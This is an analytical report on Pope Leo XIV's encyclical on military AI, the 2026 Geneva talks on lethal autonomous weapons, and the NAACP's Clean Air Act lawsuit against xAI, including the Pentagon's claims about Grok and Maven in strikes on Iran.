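In paragraph 197, Pope Leo writes that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control. He concludes that the use of AI in war needs "the most rigorous ethical constraints", but not that armies must give it up. His firmest prohibition, in paragraph 198, is against entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He argues that moral judgment requires conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of another human being as a person, which calculation can't supply. He adds that "no algorithm can make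 war morally acceptable", and that AI makes conflict faster and more impersonal.

Paragraphs 199 and 200 are more practical. Leo sets these conditions:

- The chain of responsibility for a strike must be "identifiable and verifiable". It includes the people who design and train the technology as well as those who authorize and use it.
- Speed and efficiency must never be the supreme motive for irreversible decisions in war.
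- Target selection must not confuse combatants with civilians.
- People must be able to reconstruct how any system used in war contributed to a decision, so that blame does not end up with "the machine".
- The decision to use lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Nobody may delegate it to "opaque or automated processes".
- Governments need a shared framework, including at the international level, to slow the arms race and protect civilians.

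In paragraph 198, Leo supports building values and sound judgment into AI systems, and "allowing AI models to establish appropriate boundaries". The exclusions in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon were contract terms, not traits of a model, so he was not endorsing them. But his remark fits poorly with Hegseth's January order that every AI contract must permit "any lawful use".

### Commentary on the encyclical in July

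Love, Liz Amsden and Craig Douglas Albert all wrote about the encyclical in the weeks after the filing. Their essays start from the pope's text and their arguments do not depend on Stanley's statement, although a reader could easily mistake the essays for reactions to the Grok disclosure.

In the July/August issue of Arms Control Today, Love argues that the US government has "largely abdicated" its role in setting safeguards for AI, and that citizens, AI developers and international organizations should therefore not leave the important decisions to a technological elite. She criticizes Musk for regarding humanity as a "biological boot loader" (a small program that starts a larger one) for superintelligence, not for his Pentagon contract.

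Love's argument that the public should help decide how AI develops fits the Mississippi lawsuit better than the strikes. The NAACP was using the courts to gain some say over a data center, and the government wanted to stop it. Anyone who agrees with Love has a reason to object to the government's motion, whatever Grok did in Iran.

Amsden (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical “Magnifica Humanitas” Actually Addressed an Issue*, comes closer to discussing the war. Her column appeared on 2 July on CityWatch, a Los Angeles opinion site, for the 250th anniversary of American independence. She complains that the press has focused on the pope's comments about AI and neglected his opposition to war. She asks why the US government is "so intent on murdering so many people in so many countries", and refers to what Americans have experienced "in recent months". This presumably includes Iran, though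 she does not name it there.

Amsden also goes further than the pope, who accepts a narrow right of self-defense. She writes that war for political or financial ends can never be justified, "even when couched in the language of peace or self-defense". Her objection would apply to the bombing of Iran even if the military had planned every strike on paper, so it doesn't depend on how much Grok contributed and can't be used to judge whether Grok made the strikes worse.

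### Albert's case for military AI

*A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) defends the kind of work Stanley was promoting, though not the strikes themselves. The essay appeared on 6 July in War on the Rocks, a national security publication. Albert directs the graduate programs in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University. He became a Catholic more than 20 years ago and once considered entering the priesthood.

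Albert agrees with the pope that every human life has a dignity that others must protect, but he differs on what that protection requires. He argues that democracies facing rival powers and an AI arms race must be ready to use AI responsibly in war, because otherwise they can't defend the people whose dignity is at stake. He wants them to continue developing military AI, "but with much better, stronger guardrails".

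The pope anticipated this argument. In paragraph 205 he describes the view that it would be irresponsible not to prepare for conflict, and replies that the irresponsible course is Realpolitik, which teaches people to accept war as inevitable. Albert thinks preparation protects people from aggressors, while Leo thinks it makes war seem normal and therefore more likely. Both effects can be real at once. Stanley assumes Albert's view in warning that the Pentagon must "keep pace with adversaries."

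Albert also denies that just war theory is outdated. He lists its usual conditions: a proper authority must be defending against grave and certain aggression, peaceful means must have failed, and the defense must have serious prospects of success and not cause greater evils than it prevents. In his reading, the pope thinks modern technology and communications have made such wars unnecessary.

That reading is doubtful. The tools Leo names in paragraph 192 are "dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness", none of which is a technology, and his main complaint is that governments misuse the theory. Albert could make a stronger point from the encyclical. Leo writes in paragraph 197 that force is permissible only as a last resort and in legitimate self-defense, and in paragraph 203 he regrets the decline of proportionality. Both ideas belong to the theory he calls outdated. Strict self-defense also seems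 hard to tell from aggression without conditions like those Albert describes.

But to justify Operation Epic Fury on Albert's terms, someone would still have to show that Iran posed a grave and certain threat in February and that peaceful alternatives had failed. Stanley's statement does not support that case, because the speed of a bombing campaign has no bearing on whether it was just.

Albert and the pope disagree about war, but they are closer on the narrower question of software like Maven. Leo's conditions in paragraphs 199 and 200 could serve as the guardrails Albert wants. The Pentagon's record was poor by that standard, since it had left most positions in its responsible-AI office unfilled and cut the staff who worked on civilian harm. Supporters of responsible military AI have as much reason to object to this as the pope does.

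### From July to the October appeal

The Vatican kept campaigning on military AI after the encyclical. In July it promoted a Rome Declaration that proposed limits on military AI and progress toward nuclear disarmament. In its headline, the Spanish-language Catholic news site InfoVaticana emphasized keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons (*El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional para impedir que la inteligencia artificial*, 2026).

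In August the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, issued their own appeal. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric repeating "with even greater urgency" the call for rules on autonomous weapons that they had made three years earlier. They wanted a binding treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that deliberately target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The text on the ICRC's website urged states to use a conference in Geneva that November to start negotiating.

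Leo backed the same goal on Friday 30 October, in an address at the Vatican and a post on X. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he encouraged the governments due to meet in Geneva to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". He also insisted that decisions about human life and the use of force remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight".

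The second demand is broader than the first, because a military can violate it without owning any autonomous weapons. The pope applied the same principle to legal responsibility. He opposed legal personhood for AI systems because it could leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity", and he called for independent oversight and remedies for those harmed. Crootof's proposal to compensate victims of wartime accidents would be one such remedy.

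It would be wrong to present Leo's appeal for a ban as his answer to Stanley. Silverman's Newsweek report on the appeal mentions neither Grok nor Iran. The Holy See, the Church's central government, has sought a ban for more than a decade, and Pope Francis made a similar appeal to G7 leaders in 2024.

### Which demands apply to Grok

A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strikes that Stanley described, because a person using Maven gives the order to attack, and no evidence has emerged that the software attacked anything in Iran by itself. Critics of Grok's use who cite the pope's call for such a ban are therefore citing the wrong part of his teaching.

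Leo's rule against entrusting lethal decisions to machines is harder to apply. An officer who approves a strike has not obviously handed over the decision, but if software ranked the targets and summarized the evidence, it has already settled part of the question. Leo seems to have considered such cases, since he objected to "opaque" processes as well as automated ones, and a process can be opaque to an officer even when the strike requires his order.

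The October wording is the more useful test for decision-support software. For oversight to be *effective*, the officer must be able to reject a target and have enough time to find a reason to. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed the 2,000 targets, so nobody outside the military can tell whether the review met the pope's standard.

*Informed* oversight requires the officer to know the facts that matter. The strike on the Minab school appears to fail this test, however senior the officer who approved it, because the military apparently did not know that the building was a school, probably because of an old database. The pope's condition therefore applies to the whole targeting process, and removing the language model would not satisfy it.

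An officer who reads a summary written by a language model needs to know that a model wrote it, what the model read, and how often it makes mistakes on this kind of material. The Pentagon has not published tests of the Grok Gov Model that would show its error rate on such material.

Leo also says oversight must be *responsible*. Like Amir Husain, he wants people and not machines to take the blame, but in paragraph 199 he includes those who designed and trained the system as well as the officer. xAI, Palantir and Anthropic would therefore all have to answer for their part.

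This standard is demanding but incomplete, because Leo does not explain how to divide responsibility among an officer, a software company and the people who maintain a database. If all of them are accountable in general, each can blame the others. That may be why he also wants a verifiable chain of responsibility, so that someone can establish who did what.

Maven might help with that, because a single platform could make it easier to record each step. But even a complete record of what a language model read and wrote would not show why the model left something out, and the record would be of little use to the public if the military kept it secret.

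Of Leo's conditions, the one about speed most directly challenges Stanley, who gave "greatly increased operational efficiency" as the reason to value Grok. But praising efficiency does not make it the supreme motive, and software that saves time can give staff longer to check each target. Hegseth's January memo is better evidence that the Pentagon had the priorities the pope condemns, because in it Hegseth treated slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Leo took nearly the opposite view in October, when he valued a reliable system above an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences people can't foresee or control.

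### What the Geneva talks decided

The November meeting was a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

The Holy See submitted a position paper calling for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It also wanted governments to prohibit any such weapon that targets people or would foreseeably kill or injure them by accident. The second part of the prohibition is stricter than the ordinary law of war, which allows some expected harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See also warned that opposing forces' algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways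 and escalate a conflict before anyone could control it.

InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the Holy See wanted the moratorium to begin at once, while governments negotiated a binding treaty that would prohibit the worst systems and regulate the rest. The Holy See argued that judging proportionality and telling combatants from civilians require human virtues that no machine has. It also revived a 2021 proposal for an international organization to supervise AI.

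That same week Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Bulgaria, said that the pope considers just war theory superseded. The diplomats' paper did not enter that dispute or question the right to armed defense, according to InfoVaticana. A Catholic who shares Albert's view of just war could therefore still support much of the paper.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the talks and at the end rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots,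 a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

Early on Saturday 21 November, after the talks had run past their deadline, delegates settled on the verb "elaborate". A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Governments will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. The change of verb let opponents of a treaty agree to more work without committing to one.

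The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step after more than ten years of discussion. He told AFP that the experts should work out which weapons international law can forbid and which it can regulate, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

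The outcome fell short of what Leo had asked for. States agreed to neither a ban nor a moratorium, and the text they eventually produce may be voluntary. The shared framework he called for in paragraph 200 is still possible.

Even a binding treaty might not have changed how the United States used AI in Iran. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, complained in Geneva that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was already on the battlefield. Maven and Grok are part of that cycle, but the experts' mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons, and the UN's definition of those weapons excludes systems in which a person approves each strike, even if the approval takes seconds. To bring such systems under the new rules, the experts would have to specify what counts as meaningful human control, and either the United States or Russia could block the result.

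## What the plaintiffs, Congress, the public and the Pentagon did next

The lawsuit that had produced Stanley's statement continued in Mississippi for the rest of the year. The plaintiffs spent the summer and autumn fighting the government's claim that it had the power to end their case, and they had little reason to argue about Iran.

In October, Chief District Judge Debra Brown let the plaintiffs' lawsuit proceed. She ruled that the government could join the case but could not end it, and then denied xAI's request to dismiss it. She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, and no court is known to have examined whether Grok did what Stanley said it did.

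### How a right to join became a right to end the case

The Clean Air Act lets the government join a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time". The U.S. Department of Justice derived a power to end the suit from that clause:

1. Anyone who joins a case by right becomes a full party, with the same procedural rights as the original ones.
2. Under Rule 41 of the federal court rules, a plaintiff may drop a case without the judge's permission if the defendant has not yet filed an answer or a motion for summary judgment. xAI had filed neither.
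3. The government would join as a plaintiff, so it could drop the case.
4. This would end the NAACP's claims too, because Congress gave the government the main role in enforcing the Act and private citizens only a supporting one.

The fourth step is the weak one. A plaintiff who drops a case normally gives up its own claims, but the government had no claims against xAI and wanted to give up the NAACP's instead.

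To justify this, the government relied on *Gwaltney*, a 1987 Supreme Court decision about the similar Clean Water Act. The Court had described a hypothetical case in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a polluter to comply and agreed not to seek penalties. It reasoned that citizens would undermine the agency's decision if they could then sue for those penalties. The EPA had acted against the polluter in that example, but it had brought no case against xAI. The government answered that it had not neglected its duty, because it had considered the NAACP's suit and found it contrary to the public interest.

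The Act gives the government one explicit way to block a citizen suit, which is to file its own case against the polluter first and pursue it diligently. The government did not want to sue xAI. It argued that making the president prosecute a company to block a citizen suit would intrude even further on his authority.

The government argued that only the executive should decide whether to seek penalties, because Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president and any penalties the NAACP won would go to the US Treasury. It also argued that the judge should read the Act in a way that avoided a conflict with the Constitution.

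The government drew much of its support from dissenting opinions. In a 2000 dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia complained that citizen suits could turn a private group into "a self-appointed mini-EPA", but the government conceded that Judge Brown had to follow the majority. It also cited the False Claims Act, a fraud law under which private people sue in the government's name. That law expressly lets the government dismiss their suits, which the government presented as one reason courts have upheld the law. But the comparison suggests that when Congress wants the government to have such a power, it grants it explicitly.

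### What the security reasons could justify

Besides Stanley's declaration, the government's brief cited two executive orders from January 2025 as policy reasons, one on expanding energy supply and the other on American dominance in AI. Stanley's declaration was the most dramatic reason because it tied the turbines to a war.

His warning was about losing electricity and computing capacity, but the government objected to every remedy the NAACP wanted, including fines, which would not themselves shut down any turbines. The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million. That is roughly 0.2 percent of the data center's price, which Daly and Condon put at $20 billion. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation, the total could reach $1.2 billion a year, which would be a serious penalty.

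Stanley's statement is therefore a much stronger reason to oppose a sudden shutdown than to cancel the whole suit. According to xAI's October brief, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs had suggested a narrower role for the government, either joining on the defendants' side or advising the court as an outsider. xAI replied that the Clean Air Act did not support this.

The declaration would have been more useful at the injunction hearing, where the government could have argued that the military needed the power, and the NAACP could have asked what Grok did in Iran and how much of its computing depended on Southaven.

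### How the plaintiffs, former regulators and Harvard replied

The NAACP and its lawyers at the environmental law groups Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) responded on 16 June. NAACP's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI* (2026) dismissed the government's "vague national security concerns" and argued that the Clean Air Act has no national-security exemption from claims like these. It said companies with federal contracts must obey the law like any others.

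Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* doesn't mention Iran. News outlets would soon headline the 2,000 targets, but the plaintiffs treated the military argument as a distraction. "This isn't about national security," said Laura Thoms, Earthjustice's director of enforcement. She added that the government was turning communities into "sacrifice zones" so that companies could build data centers faster.

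"Vague" is a fair word for the link between the turbines and the strikes, though not for Stanley's figures.

Other parts of the NAACP's statement are less exact. It said the government never disputed that xAI was emitting unlawful pollution. The government did not discuss the emissions in any detail, but it relied on Mississippi's finding that the turbines needed no permit. If that finding is right, the central charge fails. The NAACP also complained that the government wanted to cancel suits "without even giving a reason". The government gave several reasons but denied that a judge could review them, which would leave a plaintiff in much the same position.

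SELC's litigation director, Kym Meyer, warned of "large-scale pay-to-pollute corruption" but offered no evidence that xAI had paid for the government's help. Her warning makes more sense as a point about incentives. If an administration could end citizen suits at will, a company facing one would have a strong reason to seek its favor.

The next day, the Environmental Protection Network, a group of more than 750 former EPA staff, also objected in *Trump DOJ Asks Court for Executive Veto Over Citizen Clean Air Lawsuits* (2026). David Uhlmann, who once ran the EPA's enforcement office, said the government would turn the right to sue into "a permission slip the Executive Branch can revoke".

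The group was more willing than the plaintiffs to discuss the military. It listed places where the government had accepted pollution as a consequence of national defense, including Vieques in Puerto Rico, where decades of naval bombing left contamination. These examples show why residents might distrust an official who says the armed forces need a polluting plant, though they aren't evidence that the Southaven turbines are dangerous.

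The Environmental Protection Network also feared that the theory would spread to other environmental laws and then to private suits over civil rights, fraud and antitrust. The first danger is real, since the government described the citizen-suit provisions in those environmental laws as similar. The second is less immediate, since the government's brief expressly accepted private suits under civil rights and antitrust law, because the people who bring them usually seek compensation for their own losses. A later administration might reject that distinction, but the government did not ask the judge to do so in its June motion.

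The most detached assessment came from *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, by Harvard Law School's Environmental and Energy Law Program. It called the motion the first in which the United States had joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it. Courts had limited citizen suits in minor ways, but none had accepted the motion's central claim that a federal decision not to enforce a law stops everyone else from enforcing it. The program also noted that the government had departed from its past positions.

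Harvard EELP thought the government had largely failed to explain how a rule about diligent prosecution could let it block a suit without prosecuting anyone. That is slightly harsh, because the government did offer the constitutional explanation described above in its brief, but it had no case in which a court had accepted that explanation for a citizen suit.

### July to September

The NAACP asked Judge Brown to strike the government's filing. On 7 July the government replied that the request "falls woefully short of the high bar for striking filings", according to MLex's *US defends right to intervene in NAACP's xAI air pollution lawsuit* (2026).

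Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, reported on 8 July that the Justice Department had added EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin as a supporter of its June motion to correct an apparent mistake. The mistake was presumably that the motion had named only the United States, while the Clean Air Act gives the right to join a citizen suit to the EPA administrator.

Zeldin's support was awkward for the EPA. A drone filmed turbines running at Southaven nearly two weeks after the agency had ruled that such turbines need permits, according to a caption in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. If Earthjustice describes the ruling correctly, the EPA was trying to stop a suit based on much the same view of the law as its own.

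In an August telephone conference, Judge Brown said she intended to deny dismissal, but she did not issue a written order. *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (Moltzen, 2026) reported on 3 September that the government had asked her either to let it join the case or to pause the proceedings while it appealed.

On 18 September the government appealed anyway to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, arguing that the judge's delay amounted to a "constructive denial" of its request. It also asked the Fifth Circuit to halt the case, because the hearing on the NAACP's request for an injunction, originally set for 24 August, had not yet taken place.

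The Fifth Circuit refused to halt it because Brown had not yet ruled. She later called the appeal premature, according to the timeline in The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Abre' Conner, who directs the NAACP's environmental justice work, said the appeals court had recognized the importance of "Civil Procedure 101".

### What xAI told the appeals court

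xAI's brief of 12 October supported the government's request for a pause. Besides claiming that the military relied on Grok for targeting, the company made a much larger prediction than Stanley had. It said that if the judge granted the injunction, "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function", hundreds of millions of users of Grok and other models would feel the effects, and xAI would lose billions of dollars. Stanley had warned of something more limited, that the Pentagon would be less able to upgrade Grok and to meet sudden demand.

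According to Bot Mutiny, xAI wrote in the brief that the Southaven facilities also support other companies' models, "like Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini". This complicates the national-security argument because the government was defending a power supply that also served Anthropic, which Hegseth had declared a supply chain risk in February.

This makes a sudden shutdown more harmful to the public, because more people would lose a service. But it also suggests that the site has commercial capacity the Pentagon might be able to use in an emergency.

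xAI also defended the turbines themselves. It said that a state order set a retirement date for each one, that it had already removed "nearly a dozen", and that the site was moving to permanent power with permits. If so, the military's dependence on the disputed turbines was temporary too. But the plant had grown quickly before it began to shrink. The complaint in April counted at least 27 turbines, and the NAACP counted 59 in June, when it put their potential emissions at more than 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. For the original 27 the figure was about 1,700 tons. Both figures describe what the turbines could emit, not what anyone measured.

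The company argued that the turbines had not caused and would not cause violations of air-quality standards, and that regulators classify the Memphis and Southaven area as meeting the federal limits for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. This is relevant to how much harm the plant does, but it doesn't settle whether xAI needed a permit, because one of the programs the NAACP cites requires permits to keep new plants from spoiling the air in areas that meet the limits.

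### The rulings of 19 and 30 October

Judge Brown ruled on the government's motion on Monday 19 October. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation of the Clean Air Act" that would let the government dismiss a citizen suit unilaterally, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). She also wrote that she did not share the government's "serious constitutional doubts".

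Brown reasoned that Congress wanted citizens to be able to sue when regulators declined to, and that it gave government enforcers one way to prevent such a suit, by bringing and diligently pursuing their own. In 1990 Congress rejected an amendment that would have let the EPA administrator take over a citizen's claims for penalties and end them. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports that Brown gave this history little weight. She thought it showed at most that some members believed the administrator lacked that power under the existing law.

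Brown called the national-security reasons irrelevant to the motion, a view close to the government's own position in June. She did not find that Grok was unimportant to the military or that he had exaggerated, so her order is not evidence against him.

Eleven days later, on 30 October, Brown denied xAI's separate motion to dismiss. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) and *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describe the ruling. The table shows how she answered the main arguments in both decisions.

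| Argument | Who made it | Judge Brown's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The government may join the case | Justice Department | Yes |
| Having joined, it may end the case | Justice Department | No |
| The NAACP has no right to sue | xAI | The Clean Air Act gives it one |
| The turbines are "mobile" and so exempt from permits | xAI | They are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air plan |
| The state regulator said they were exempt | xAI | It did tell xAI so, but its view does not bind the court |
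| Citizen suits are unconstitutional | xAI | No, because plaintiffs sue on their own behalf |

The fourth answer may matter most in Southaven. xAI had claimed its turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers, and the judge rejected that reading of the law. She still has to decide whether the company violated the Clean Air Act, but xAI can no longer expect to win in her court on the trailer argument alone.

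In *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, Ireland (2026) emphasized the ruling that the NAACP could sue at all. Conner called it "another important victory". Stan wrote that SpaceX had not commented publicly.

### The government tries again

Brown had given the government until 23 October to file a formal claim if it wanted to take part in the case. It filed a crossclaim (a claim against another party in the same lawsuit) against the NAACP that day. It asked Brown to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States", an argument she had rejected four days earlier.

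The government's security language had become stronger by October. In June it wrote that the NAACP threatened the power supply for AI innovation that "supports" military operations. The October version called it "Super Intelligence innovation that is essential to" those operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). Both versions cite the same declaration, so the stronger wording did not come from a new sworn statement about the war.

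The crossclaim also repeated the line about 2,000 targets, again with Grok as the subject, although Stanley had written that workflows in Maven enabled the strikes. Moltzen mistakenly reported the October sentence as Stanley's own claim about Grok, an understandable error because the government's lawyers had by then introduced the quotation that way twice. The court papers thus became more definite about the software's role in Iran without any new evidence for it.

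The government was probably trying to meet Brown's deadline and prepare an appeal, where its chances may be better, and probably didn't expect her to change her mind. In a 2024 citizen suit against ExxonMobil, eight judges of the Fifth Circuit joined an opinion warning that such suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Seven others saw no such problem, partly because the government had supported that suit, but it opposed the NAACP's.

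The 30 October ruling is the latest step listed on Earthjustice's page about the case. No later decision on the crossclaim or the preliminary injunction is known. If Brown considers shutting down the turbines, the public-interest test could make the military's need for Grok relevant for the first time.

### Congress and the Pentagon after the disclosure

Members of Congress raised the Minab strike and AI companies' access to classified networks in July, but they had already raised both in March, before Stanley's statement. There is no sign that the statement prompted the September testimony about the speed of AI-assisted targeting.

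In September 2026 the Pentagon extended access to Grok, along with ChatGPT, to about three million personnel. That figure doesn't show how many of them use either model or what they use it for. An analyst using Grok inside Maven is doing work like what Stanley described, but a clerk drafting a memo with it is not.

In October, xAI's brief said the Pentagon was also a customer that "deploys Grok for active military operations". In June, Stanley had cited the strikes as an example from a campaign whose offensive phase the government had declared over. The brief described military use in the present tense, but gave no more detail than Stanley had about what the model did.
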